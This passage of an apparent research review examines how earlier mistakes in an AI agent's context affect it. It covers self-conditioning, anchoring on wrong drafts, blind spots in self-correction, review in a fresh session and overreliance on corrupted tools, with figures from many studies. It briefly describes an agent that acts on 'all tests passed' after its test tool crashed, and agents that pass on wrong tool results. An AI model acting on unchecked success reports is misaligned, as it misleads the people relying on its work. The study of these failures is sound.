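Serval sees no conflict between the counter and the running total. To update the total, the model has to look up a new number and add it, and its earlier answers don't contain the result. The counter only goes up by one, so after answering 1, 2, 3, 4, a model can get the next answer right by continuing the pattern. Sinha and colleagues blame this tendency to continue patterns for self-conditioning, but here it is enough to produce the correct answer, as long as the pattern in the transcript is correct.

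In Serval's test, the harness added ten to the counter in one of the model's own answers at around step 100, then let the run continue. In all 20 runs, the counter was still ten too high 16 to 20 steps later. This resembles a cascade error. By Sinha and colleagues' measure of turn accuracy, the model was updating the counter correctly, but from the wrong starting point. When the harness put the true count before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct value within two steps.

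The counter could also fail without any planted error. When Serval placed a block of irrelevant text before each new record, the counter failed in all 20 runs on both machines, while mistakes in the codes and sums did not detectably increase. In shorter runs of 200 steps, the irrelevant text made the counter fail in 15 of 20 runs. It failed in none when the harness also stated the true count before each message, but in 19 when neutral text of the same length replaced that statement. An agent can therefore lose track of a value because of what the harness adds to its context, even if it has made no earlier mistake.

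The model got worse at spotting duplicates. Before step 200, it made its first duplicate error at a rate of about 0.2% per step, and after step 200 at about 1.1%. Self-conditioning could have been the cause, so Serval counted again using only steps that came before the run's first error of any kind. On one machine, there were 3 duplicate errors in 2,682 such steps before step 200 and 5 in 385 after it. The other machine gave almost the same result. The rate still rose when the transcript contained no errors, so self-conditioning can't be the whole explanation, though eight or fewer errors per machine is little evidence. By the later steps, the model also had more codes to remember, and it had seen some of the duplicated codes 300 steps earlier.

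### Mistakes an agent makes on its own

The planted histories are good evidence that errors in a transcript can cause further errors. Sinha and colleagues set the number of wrong answers, so task difficulty can't explain the difference. But the planted histories don't show how large the effect is in an agent's own runs, where mistakes may be rarer, may cluster on the hard steps, and may be the kind that the model is likely to accept as correct. The planted errors also weren't marked as errors. A coding agent often gets an error message after a failed action, and the running-total experiment doesn't show whether such a message would reduce the effect or, as in Gumaan's office tasks, slightly increase the pressure to repeat.

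*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) raises a further problem: these experiments have no environment. The wrong total in the transcript is both a record of a past mistake and the value from which the next step has to start. For the agent in the shop example, the record and the starting point are separate, because its bad edit to the pricing code is in the file as well as the transcript. Deleting the edit from the transcript leaves it in the file.

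Evidence from real runs is easier to find but harder to interpret. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs and estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a set of research questions, 33% on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form. These estimates include not only loss of accuracy on new steps but also runs in which the agent repeated a mistake or misjudged its progress because of its earlier output. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that whether a step in such tasks was correct is often a matter of opinion.

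Wang and colleagues cite a result closer to the shop example. In SWE-agent, an early coding agent, GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Wang and colleagues warn that task difficulty may partly explain results like this.

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) removes some of that doubt by comparing steps within the same run. The data come from 22 models that each attempted 108 office and software tasks three times. Lee looked at cases where the same model solved a task in some runs and failed it in others, and classed a tool as unusual if it appeared in half or fewer of the task's successful runs. After a call to an unusual tool, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual too, against a baseline of 18.1%. The effect was somewhat stronger in failed runs.

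This seems to be weaker evidence of cause and effect than Wang and colleagues suggest by counting it alongside the planted histories. An unusual call isn't necessarily a mistake, and agents tend to use a tool several times in a row. An agent with a good reason to open a calendar that most other runs never used may well make three calendar calls, and all three would count as drift. Lee acknowledges that something else about a run could affect both its choice of tools and its success, and proposes testing this by copying a run once it has begun to drift, letting one copy continue unchanged, and steering the other back to the usual tools.

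## Staying close to a wrong first draft

Suppose the shop's owner notices that the agent's fix overcharges some customers, rejects it and asks for another. The agent has no failed command to repeat, and it can now read in its context that the first fix was wrong. Its second fix may still remove one of the two subtractions, in slightly different code, because the first fix did. We call this anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an earlier draft of a solution even after it has been rejected. In self-conditioning, by contrast, errors on earlier steps lower accuracy on a new step.

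The term "anchoring" comes from psychology. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 gave a median estimate of 25%, and those who saw it stop at 65 gave 45%.

In both models and people, information that deserves no weight still shifts the answer. But unlike a random number, a draft usually contains some correct steps, so a model that makes some use of it isn't necessarily making a mistake. The human result also doesn't tell us why a draft influences a model's answer.

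### Wrong drafts of hard problems

The most detailed measurements come from *Contextual Drag*, by Cheng, Zhu and colleagues at Princeton. They define contextual drag as the accuracy a model loses when its context contains a failed attempt at the problem. They tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks: four sets of competition mathematics, two sets of exam questions, a test of code reasoning and a number puzzle called Game of 24. To save money, they tested the three commercial models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro) only on the mathematics.

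For each task, Cheng and colleagues took the three open models that did best without a draft and used their wrong solutions as drafts. They kept only the problems on which these three models had given at least two right and two wrong answers. That left 10 of the 30 problems in AIME24, the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. A second attempt is most useful on problems like these, which a model can solve but often doesn't. The losses would probably be smaller across a whole exam, which also includes easy problems.

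Each model tried each problem 16 times without a draft, 16 times with one wrong draft and 16 times with two. When there was a draft, the prompt included instructions to check it step by step, give a verdict and then write a correct solution, reusing any sound ideas.

With one wrong draft in context, most open models lost 10 to 20 percentage points on the mathematics problems, and often more on the other tasks. On AIME24, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, fell from 51.9% to 17.5%, while GPT-5 fell from 88.8% to 88.1%, or one fewer correct answer out of 160. But GPT-5 lost about six points on each of the two 2025 competitions, while Gemini 3 Pro lost at most four on any of them.

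A second wrong draft often lowered scores further. On Game of 24, Qwen3-32B scored 78.5% with no draft, 43.4% with one and 25.5% with two. Extra attempts didn't make up for a wrong draft. GPT-OSS-20B's chance of solving an AIME24 problem at least once in five attempts fell from 83% without a draft to 40% with one.

The contrast between GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5 is less clear than it looks, partly because of the instruction to check the draft. When Cheng and colleagues removed that instruction, GPT-OSS-20B scored 41.3% on AIME24 with a wrong draft in its context. About two-thirds of its loss therefore appeared only when it was told to check the draft before solving the problem. On graduate-level science questions, however, Nemotron-32B did better with the instruction (49.4%) than without it (39.4%).

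The drafts did not always come from the model under test, which also complicates the results. GPT-OSS-20B was never among the three best open models on any task, so it read only other models' mistakes. GPT-5 also read only other models' mistakes, and it may have found the errors of weaker models easy to spot. An agent usually reads its own drafts, which contain the mistakes it is most inclined to make.

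*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) compared two ways of having small coding models retry a task after a failure. The model got either the original request alone or the request with its failed program and a bare notice that the program was wrong. With up to eight retries, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder solved 74.9% of tasks when it could not see its failed program and 68.8% when it could. The 7-billion-parameter version solved 82.0% without seeing it and 80.2% with it, a difference that could be chance.

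In the setups that showed a model its failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% when the model started afresh. Adding two solved programs from other tasks did no measurable harm, so the extra length doesn't explain the loss. The larger models stayed about as close to their drafts as the smaller ones, but Verma thinks the larger models lost less because their failed drafts were better.

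### Measuring the resemblance

A model can also keep the plan of a draft and change the details, which is harder to recognize than a near-identical program. Cheng and colleagues measured this using Game of 24. The player must make 24 from four whole numbers between 1 and 13 with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number once.

Suppose the numbers are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the wrong draft is (4 × 8) − (6 ÷ 2), which makes 29. We can draw this as a tree with a minus sign at the top, a multiplication sign and a division sign below it, and the four numbers at the bottom. The tree edit distance between two solutions is the smallest number of changes that turns one tree into the other. Each change inserts, deletes or relabels one item.

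| New attempt | Result | Change from the draft | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4 × 8) − (6 − 2) | 28 | ÷ becomes − | 1 |
| (4 × 8) − (6 + 2) | 24 | ÷ becomes + | 1 |
| (4 + 8) + (6 × 2) | 24 | All three operations change | 3 |

The first two attempts keep the draft's plan of making 32 and then subtracting something, but one is still wrong and the other solves the puzzle. A short distance therefore means an answer resembles the draft, not that it is wrong.

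Across the models, solutions written with a wrong draft in the context were closer to that draft than solutions written without it. This was still true when Cheng and colleagues gave the models two drafts. It was also true when they removed the line that allowed the models to reuse sound ideas, so the models were not just following an instruction to build on the draft. But the distances alone don't show that the resemblance caused the wrong answers, since a model could also stay close to a draft by keeping its correct parts.

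### When the model knows the draft is wrong

Perhaps the models failed to detect the mistake. The prompt allowed them to adopt a draft they judged correct, so a model that wrongly approved the draft would repeat its answer. If this were the whole explanation, the loss should disappear once the model judges the draft wrong.

Cheng and colleagues checked this in two ways. They changed the prompt so that it stated several times that the draft's final answer was incorrect and told the model not to copy it. They also went back to the original runs and counted only the attempts in which the model itself had declared the draft incorrect. These are the scores on the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament:

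| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Draft labeled wrong | Model judged it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% | 27.1% | 33.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 48.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% |
| Nemotron-7B | 63.1% | 54.2% | 59.2% | 72.1% |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4% | 65.5% | 77.1% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.3% | 34.2% | 33.9% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% | 36.9% | 42.9% | 51.4% |

The last column leaves out up to three problems per model, because the model never judged the draft wrong on them.

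On these problems, much of the loss seems to come from models failing to notice that the draft is wrong. Nemotron-32B lost 15 points with an unlabeled draft but only 3 with a labeled one. In attempts where they judged the draft wrong, all the models except GPT-OSS-20B did about as well as they did without a draft, or better.

The last column makes the models look better than they are because it counts only the attempts that correctly spotted the mistake, which favors good attempts, as Cheng and colleagues point out. Nemotron's gains therefore don't show that a wrong draft is useful. The remaining losses are stronger evidence of harm because they appear despite this bias. GPT-OSS-20B still lost 23 points on the tournament problems after rejecting the draft. On GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions, four of the six models lost between 9 and 20 points.

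On GPQA, all six models scored between 1 and 15 points lower with a draft labeled as wrong than with no draft, even though the questions are multiple choice and ruling out one answer should make them easier. On MMLU-Redux, a set of more general exam questions, five of the six models scored higher with the labeled draft than without one.

One model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored lower with a labeled draft than with an unlabeled one on all four mathematics sets. On AIME24 it scored 66.3% with no draft, 43.8% with an unlabeled draft and 25.0% with a labeled one. Cheng and colleagues don't explain this.

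They conclude that contextual drag is more than a failure of verification. Their results support this for some models and tasks, but the share of the drag that verification failures explain varies widely. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), which compared how people and models revise answers, also found that the main difficulty varied by task and model. It was either detecting which answers needed revision or producing better ones.

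### Repeated drafts

Many systems use iterative refinement, in which a model writes a solution, then repeatedly rereads and revises it. Cheng and colleagues tried this with GPT-OSS-20B. The model started without a draft, then received its previous output, right or wrong, as the draft for each later attempt. Accuracy, averaged over 16 runs, gradually declined from round to round.

They compared this with majority voting, in which the model solves the problem several times from scratch and the most common answer is chosen. Accuracy under majority voting rose steadily as the number of solutions grew. GPT-OSS-20B was reading its own drafts in this test, so it had trouble with its own mistakes as well as other models'. But it was also one of the models most affected by wrong drafts, and a stronger model might improve with refinement.

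For *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) wrote a question and a wrong reply into a conversation as if the model had already answered, repeated the pair up to ten times, and then asked the question again. Nobody in these conversations rejects the wrong answer, so the results don't separate anchoring from a failure to notice the mistake.

Accuracy fell further when the planted wrong answer was repeated. Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, Qwen3-4B averaged 65.1% with no planted answer, 58.8% after one and 49.3% after five. The much weaker Gemma-2-2B fell from 41.2% to 24.2% and then 15.7%. When Qwen3-4B got a GPQA question wrong after two planted replies, it gave the planted answer 87% of the time, compared with a third of the time if it had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Nam and colleagues had picked the planted answers at random, so the model wasn't already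 prone to these mistakes.

The effect varied widely among the commercial models. On 43 problems about shapes in space, two planted replies lowered GPT-4.1's score from 45.6% to 16.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 64.9% to 38.1%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's only from 84.6% to 79.3%.

### Rewriting the draft or training the model

Cheng and colleagues tried two ways of cleaning up a draft before the model used it. In the first, the model rewrote the draft to fix its mistakes, then solved the problem with the rewritten version in its context. In the second, the model wrote a general plan without seeing the draft, used the plan to pick out the draft's correct and useful steps, then solved the problem with only those steps in its context.

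Filtering, the second method, was more reliable. On GPQA, GPT-OSS-20B scored 47.0% with no draft and 26.7% with a wrong draft it did not have to check. Rewriting the draft raised the score to 33.3%, and filtering raised it to 43.7%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the rewriting step is subject to contextual drag, whereas the plan comes from a model that has not seen the draft. Filtering worked less well on the code reasoning task, where Qwen3-8B scored 67.5% with no draft and 51.8% with a filtered one.

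Both methods at least double the computation needed for an answer, so some of their benefit may come from this increase rather than from a cleaner context. On the 2025 Harvard-MIT problems, Nemotron-32B scored 92.0% with a filtered draft and 80.4% with no draft. A fairer comparison would give the model the same extra computation without a draft.

The other remedy was to train the model to start over after rejecting a draft. Cheng and colleagues built 80,000 training examples for GPT-OSS-20B, half with a correct draft and half with a wrong one. In each example, the model first checks the draft. If the draft is correct, the model reuses the draft's answer. If it is wrong, the example continues with a solution that GPT-OSS-20B had produced without seeing any draft.

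| Competition | No draft, before training | Wrong draft, before training | Wrong draft, after training | Correct draft, before training | Correct draft, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 51.9% | 17.5% | 40.6% | 73.1% | 50.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% | 73.6% | 49.0% |
| Harvard-MIT 2024 | 40.2% | 13.3% | 19.2% | 70.3% | 44.9% |
| Harvard-MIT 2025 | 58.6% | 21.2% | 27.8% | 76.8% | 49.1% |

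The training helped a lot on one competition and a little on the other three. It also removed most of the benefit of a correct draft, so the trained model did roughly as well with a correct solution as the original model had done with no draft. This is a serious drawback for an agent, whose earlier work is often partly right. Cheng and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. With a wrong draft, this gained between 2 and 5 points, which was no better than the fallback on any competition.

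Nam and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, but they added wrong answers to the training conversations. Compared with the same training without the added errors, this raised accuracy by an average of 43% in relative terms when the model later saw wrong answers presented as its own, and by 60% when a user suggested the wrong answer.

Some of this gain may come from a shortcut: the model may have learned to avoid any answer already in the conversation. A planted wrong answer would then help it by leaving one fewer option to consider. After the training, Gemma-2-2B scored 33.8% on GPQA with three planted wrong replies, but only 14.1% on its first attempt with none. A model using this shortcut would also avoid correct answers, so a test with correct answers planted in the conversation could show whether it explains some of the gain.

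The training did much less for mistakes the models made themselves. When Qwen3-4B made three attempts at each GPQA question, with its earlier answers in the context, it reached 54.0% with no training, 53.0% after training without planted errors and 54.0% after training with them. Nam and colleagues explain that their training keeps misleading context from disrupting what a model can already do, but doesn't teach it to solve problems it couldn't solve already.

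### Why reasoning helps with one task and not the other

In the running-total task, reasoning removed the effect of earlier errors. Sinha and colleagues suggested two reasons for this, reinforcement learning and the deletion of earlier reasoning. Cheng and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and removed the original reasoning from the drafts, but Qwen3-32B still lost 24 points on AIME24. The two suggested reasons therefore don't seem to be enough to explain why the two results differ.

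A more likely explanation is the content of the earlier errors. In the running-total task, the wrong answers are bare numbers from previous turns, and the model needs only the latest one. A draft is a full argument about the problem the model has to solve, and the prompt tells the model to read it. The model then starts from the draft's method, and it can keep that method even after rejecting one of the steps. The tasks also differ in difficulty. A reasoning model can easily redo an addition, but it may not find the right approach to the selected mathematics problems even from scratch.

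Gemini 2.5 Pro's results suggest that the conditions under which a model reasons also matter. It lost at most 5 points after one wrong draft in the mathematics tests, but 27 points after two planted replies in the spatial tests. In the spatial tests, Nam and colleagues limited its reasoning to 2,048 tokens and did not ask it to check the earlier answers. The problems were also different, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

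The early steps in a long chain of reasoning can also act as a wrong first draft. *Re²* (2026) compared models that were given the opening of an incorrect solution to continue with models that started from scratch, and concluded that the quality of the early reasoning was crucial to the final answer. It then used reinforcement learning to teach models to abandon an unpromising line of reasoning and start over.

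*Position Matters More Than Channel* (October 2026) found that a model still tends to keep a wrong answer when its earlier attempt is in the context. A short note giving the right answer corrected 80.2% of the model's wrong answers when the earlier attempt was absent, but only 23.3% when the model's own reasoning and answer appeared as its previous turn. Adding an argument for the right answer raised the latter figure to 71.4%. A model was also much harder to talk out of a correct answer when it could see that it had already given that answer.

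*AhaPro* (November 2026), a benchmark of picture puzzles, tested two newer reasoning models, Qwen 3.7 Plus and Qwen 3.8 Max. When a model had settled on a wrong answer, the test had it continue either with or without its earlier reasoning. Without the reasoning, the model still had the puzzle and a statement of the evidence that conflicted with its answer. Removing the reasoning lowered the rate at which the models kept the wrong answer, by 31.7 percentage points for Qwen 3.7 Plus and 38.6 points for Qwen 3.8 Max. But the models found the right answer only slightly more often, and removing earlier reasoning that had been correct led to more errors.

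## Why models miss their own errors and catch the same errors elsewhere

A model that overlooks a mistake in its own work may still recognize the same mistake when someone else makes it. Suppose the agent in the shop example writes in its reasoning that the checkout discount applies to every customer, when it applies only to members. The agent may make several edits based on this claim without checking it. If the shop's owner had said the same thing, the agent might have checked the code and corrected the owner.

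In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models asked to revise their reasoning without outside feedback often failed to improve it and sometimes made it worse. The models may have been unable to see the mistakes. Later studies tested this by showing a model the same mistake in different places.

### The same error in a question and in an answer

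*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests models on problems with an error planted either in the user's message, next to the question, or in the opening of the model's own answer, which Tsui wrote in advance and had the model continue. In one example, the question asks for 1 + 1 and the planted answer is 3. The model corrects the user at some length, but when the 3 is in its own answer, it stops there without correcting the error.

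The benchmark has 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 school mathematics problems with an error that GPT-4.1 inserted into the solution, and 448 harder problems with mistakes that language models really made. Tsui counts how often the model still reaches the right answer and defines the self-correction blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

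On the school problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 65.2% of the time when the error was the user's and 1.9% of the time when it was the model's own. Its blind spot is therefore 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 97%. A blind spot of zero would mean that the model did equally well in both cases.

Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. This figure compares two accuracies, and a model can do badly on both, so it isn't the share of errors that models miss. Tsui also tested two commercial models that allow a prewritten answer. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

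Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. On the school problems, it raised the models' average accuracy from 18.3% to 79.6%, close to the 88.1% they achieved when the error was the user's. Adding "But" instead raised it to 61.1%. The models were clearly able to fix most of these errors. However, every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the test can't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer. This matters because a harness that can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones would have to add the word to both.

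Besides the role label, Tsui's two versions also differ in where the model is in its reply. When the error is in the user's message, the model is starting a reply, which is a natural place to disagree, but when the error is in its own answer, it is already partway through one. Tsui acknowledges that this design can't separate the effect of the label from that of the position.

### Repeating a claim under another label

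In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) varied the label in a setting closer to an agent's. They planted a wrong intermediate claim in the agent's reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96, let the agent continue for two turns, and kept only the tasks in which it failed to correct the claim. They then told the agent to audit its reasoning and correct any wrong intermediate result.

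In the baseline, the agent received only this instruction. In the other versions, it also received a word-for-word copy of the claim as a user message, as the result of a calculator tool, or in a memory block in a system message. The original claim stayed in its reasoning. These are some of the results, with 30 tasks in each row:

| Model and task | Instruction only | User message | Tool result | Memory block |
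|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic puzzles | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning, arithmetic | 53% | 50% | 53% | 83% |

The percentages show how often the model explicitly said that the claim was wrong. In 10 of the full study's 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of the new labels raised this rate significantly, by 23 to 93 percentage points. With 30 tasks, each task accounts for 3.3 points, so the size of each increase is uncertain. After a correction for the large number of comparisons, 9 of the 12 combinations still showed a significant effect.

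A model can give the right answer without naming the error. With only the instruction, Llama-3.3-70B never named the wrong arithmetic claim, but its final answer was correct 70% of the time because it silently worked out the right value and used that. With the memory block, it named the error in 87% of tasks and gave a correct final answer in 57%, a drop that could be chance. Chen and colleagues checked final answers on arithmetic for this model and Qwen2.5-72B, and none of the labels significantly changed either model's accuracy.

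Relabeling could still help when a person or another program has to find out what went wrong. A silent correction leaves the false claim in the transcript, where a later step might pick it up. But the harness would first need a way to identify the false claim. In the experiment, the researchers knew which claim was false because they had planted it, and they acknowledge that finding the wrong step is a separate, unsolved problem.

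### Skill, training and labels

Lack of skill can't explain the results with planted errors, since the same models corrected those errors when they appeared elsewhere. It probably explains much more of why models fail to correct mistakes they made themselves. Tsui collected mistakes that three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, then showed each model its own mistakes as if they came from the user. Even then, the models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the type of problem.

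Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound on how many of the mistakes the models had the knowledge to catch, although a second attempt can also succeed by luck. In at least 89% of cases, the model did no better when the mistake seemed to be someone else's. The simplest explanation is that the model usually lacked the knowledge to avoid the mistake, and attributing the mistake to someone else doesn't supply that knowledge. The 64.5% average is therefore a poor measure of how often an agent in use overlooks an error it could have caught.

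Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. People who write example answers for a model usually write polished ones, so the examples rarely include a mistake followed by its correction. In five common sets of training examples, the median example contained no correction markers (words such as "Wait" or "However"). In two large sets of text written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

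To test this, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning sets. The blind spot shrank by 76.0%. On the school problems, accuracy after the model's own planted error rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, while accuracy after the user's error fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. That fall makes the blind spot look smaller, but most of the improvement comes from the model's higher accuracy after its own errors.

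Reasoning models also had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests. Chen and colleagues got less consistent results. DeepSeek-R1 named the planted error in all 57 of its trials, whatever the label, but Qwen3-30B named it only about half the time until the researchers added the memory block.

It is less clear that training on corrections helps with the mistakes a model makes naturally. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three models of about a billion parameters to multiply four-digit numbers and solve small Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the training solutions contained planted errors, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step. For comparison, they trained a copy of each model on correct solutions only and collected the mistakes it made.

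In multiplication, Gemma-3-1B learned to recognize 83% of planted errors but only 20% of the mistakes made by its copy. The planted errors were realistic. When Wu and colleagues generated 10,000 of them for each of 100 mistakes by a copy, at least 95% of the mistakes appeared among them word for word. But planted errors fall at random points in a solution, whereas a model makes its own mistakes where the wrong step seems likely to it, and it is also likely to accept that step on rereading. Wu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning works better because the model practices on its own mistakes. Tsui measured the effect of the 5,306 examples only on planted errors, so we don't know whether that training had the same weakness.

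The third explanation is the role label itself, and Tsui found evidence for it inside two models. Tsui recorded the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, at the end of each planted error, both when the error was in the model's own answer and when it was in the user's message. The average difference between the two gives a direction that corresponds to the error being in the model's own answer. Tsui then subtracted this direction while the model processed an error in its own answer, without changing any text. On the school problems, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 1.9% to 25.8%, still far below the 65.2% it reached when the error was in the user's message. A random change of the same size had no effect. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so the word seems to work in some other way.

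Chen and colleagues checked whether their result came from the label or merely from repeating the claim. For this they used Qwen2.5-72B on the arithmetic tasks:

| What the model received with the instruction | How often it named the error |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 17% |
| A second copy of the claim in its own reasoning | 23% |
| A copy in plain brackets, with no role label | 33% |
| A copy in a system message, tagged with a nonsense word | 30% |
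| A copy in a system message, tagged "note" | 50% |
| A copy in a system message, tagged "retrieved" | 63% |
| A copy in a system message, tagged "memory" | 70% |

Repetition alone had little effect. But the system role had no more effect than a pair of brackets unless the tag also had a suitable meaning. This is evidence against the role label being the main cause, at least in this model. The wording of the tag mattered at least as much, perhaps because "memory" and "retrieved" identify the claim as information from some source, which the model can then accept or reject.

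Chen and colleagues similarly argue that the model can check the claim but doesn't treat a passage in its own reasoning as something separate that it can name and reject. Their test of a general warning supports this interpretation. When they replaced the audit instruction with a warning that previous thoughts might contain errors, Qwen2.5-72B named the error in only 3% of tasks.

They also conclude that the word "Wait" is not essential, because a user message starting with "Wait" generally worked no better than the same message without it. This doesn't contradict Tsui, who added "Wait" to the model's own answer, without a new message prompting the model to reconsider.

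The benefit of an outside label also depends on the surrounding instructions. Qwen2.5-72B adopted a false claim from a memory block only 3.3% of the time on arithmetic problems it could solve, but 70% of the time when the prompt told it to treat the memory as true and not verify it. It was equally unlikely to adopt a false claim from a tool, which seems to conflict with evidence that agents often accept wrong tool results.

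### Review in a separate session

If models judge other people's text more critically than their own, a harness could have the same model review its work in a new session, without the conversation that produced it. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this in March 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. The model wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean, made up of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts, and Song had five errors planted in each. The model then reviewed them under four conditions:

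| Type of review | What the reviewer saw | Planted errors found | Findings that were planted errors | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session | The work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Same session | The whole conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| New session with the request | The original request and the work | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Second review in the same session | The conversation and the first review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

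F1 combines the two columns before it. The new session clearly beat a second review in the same session. It led a single review in the same session by only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance, and it found slightly fewer of the planted errors than that single review did.

The first version of the study reported a significant advantage over all three alternatives. Song later excluded one of the three runs of same-session review because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so they may not have been real model output. With that run included, the lead over a single same-session review would be significant. Language also complicates the comparison, because the reviews in new sessions were in English, those in the original session were in Korean, and the scoring program compared both with Korean descriptions of the errors.

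A follow-up in October, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), compared which errors the reviews found. On average, two reviews in new sessions both found 52% of the errors that either one found. For a review in a new session and one in the original session, the figure was 60%. If the original conversation had kept the model from noticing particular errors, we would expect less overlap when only one of the two reviews included that conversation. Starting a new session therefore doesn't seem to have changed which errors the model noticed.

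Claude and GPT-5.4 noticed partly different errors. One review by each, both in new sessions, together found 85 of the 150 planted errors, while two reviews by Claude found 64. But on the 29 pieces of work where Song could compare them, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found almost as many errors as the mixed pair (76 against 82). Some of the gain may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, not from combining the two models.

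A new session requires one more model call. Song estimates that the reviewer reads about 5,000 tokens, compared with more than 50,000 in a typical working session. The difference in cost may be smaller, because at the prices Ji quoted in 2025, reading 50,000 stored tokens costs 1.5 cents, the same as reading 5,000 fresh ones. The reviewer also has less information. In the shop example, a reviewer given only the code has no record that the owner wanted the discount subtracted once.

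A reviewer that can change the work can also break it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote solutions to 116 programming problems. In a separate call, a reviewer saw the problem and the solution and had to submit a final version without running the code. When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own solutions, it repaired 21 failing ones and broke 6 working ones, which raised its success rate from 71.6% to 84.5%. The review added 12 cents and 29 seconds per problem. Claude repaired 3 of its own solutions and broke 3, so its success rate stayed at 91.4%, and the review added 16 cents and 50 seconds per problem.

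Xiang and colleagues didn't test review in the original session, so we can't tell how much of GPT-5.5's gain came from the new session and how much from a second look. Reviewing another model's work didn't always help. GPT-5.5 repaired 3 of Claude's solutions and broke 13.

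## Believing a wrong tool result

Agents often accept wrong tool results, although the findings on relabeled claims suggest that they should be good at spotting these errors, because tool results come from outside the model. The agent in the shop example read "all tests passed" after the test tool had crashed, and went on to change the invoice code. In experiments with deliberately corrupted tools, agents often pass on a wrong result even when they can give the right answer without the tool.

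### Overreliance and reasonable trust

An agent uses tools to find out things it doesn't know, so it has to believe most of what they return. We call it overreliance when an agent adopts a wrong result that it had the means to doubt. It might already know the right answer, be able to work it out, have conflicting evidence in its context, or have a second source it could easily consult. If none of these is true, accepting the result is reasonable trust, even if it turns out to be wrong.

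Suppose the shop's owner asks the agent what it will cost to ship 12 mugs with a courier that charges $3 per kilogram. A shipping tool reports that the order weighs 9.26 kg, so the agent quotes $27.78. The weight looks plausible, but the agent has already read the product page, which says one mug weighs 350 grams, so 12 weigh 4.2 kg. The tool's figure is about 2.2 times that, and a kilogram is about 2.2 pounds, so the tool has returned pounds and labeled them kilograms. The correct price, ignoring packaging, is $12.60.

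Quoting $27.78 is overreliance, because the agent could have compared the two weights. It has no similar way to check the courier's rate, so if the courier's website is out of date, the agent will quote the wrong price without having had a reason to doubt the website. Comparing the weights works only because the product page is an independent source. If the page and the tool took their weights from the same faulty database, the weights would match and the comparison would not reveal the error.

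How much an agent should rely on a source also depends on its record and what is at stake. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), a benchmark of how models work with imperfect partners, compares each model's choices with a calculated best policy. That policy depends on the evidence about the partner so far and how much of the task remains.

### Corrupted searches, summaries and calculations

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models three tools and corrupted what the tools returned.

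The first was a web search, which the models used to answer 418 factual questions. For each question, Yang and colleagues chose a wrong answer and had another model rewrite the search results to support it. In the main test, the wrong answer was a real value that was once correct or easy to confuse with the right one. For a question about the current German chancellor, for example, it was the former chancellor Olaf Scholz.

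The second was a sub-agent, another model that summarizes documents. The researchers replaced one of the main claims in each summary with a false one. The third was a code executor, which runs Python programs, and the models used it for 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers multiplied or divided every number it printed by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and in half the problems they also reversed the sign.

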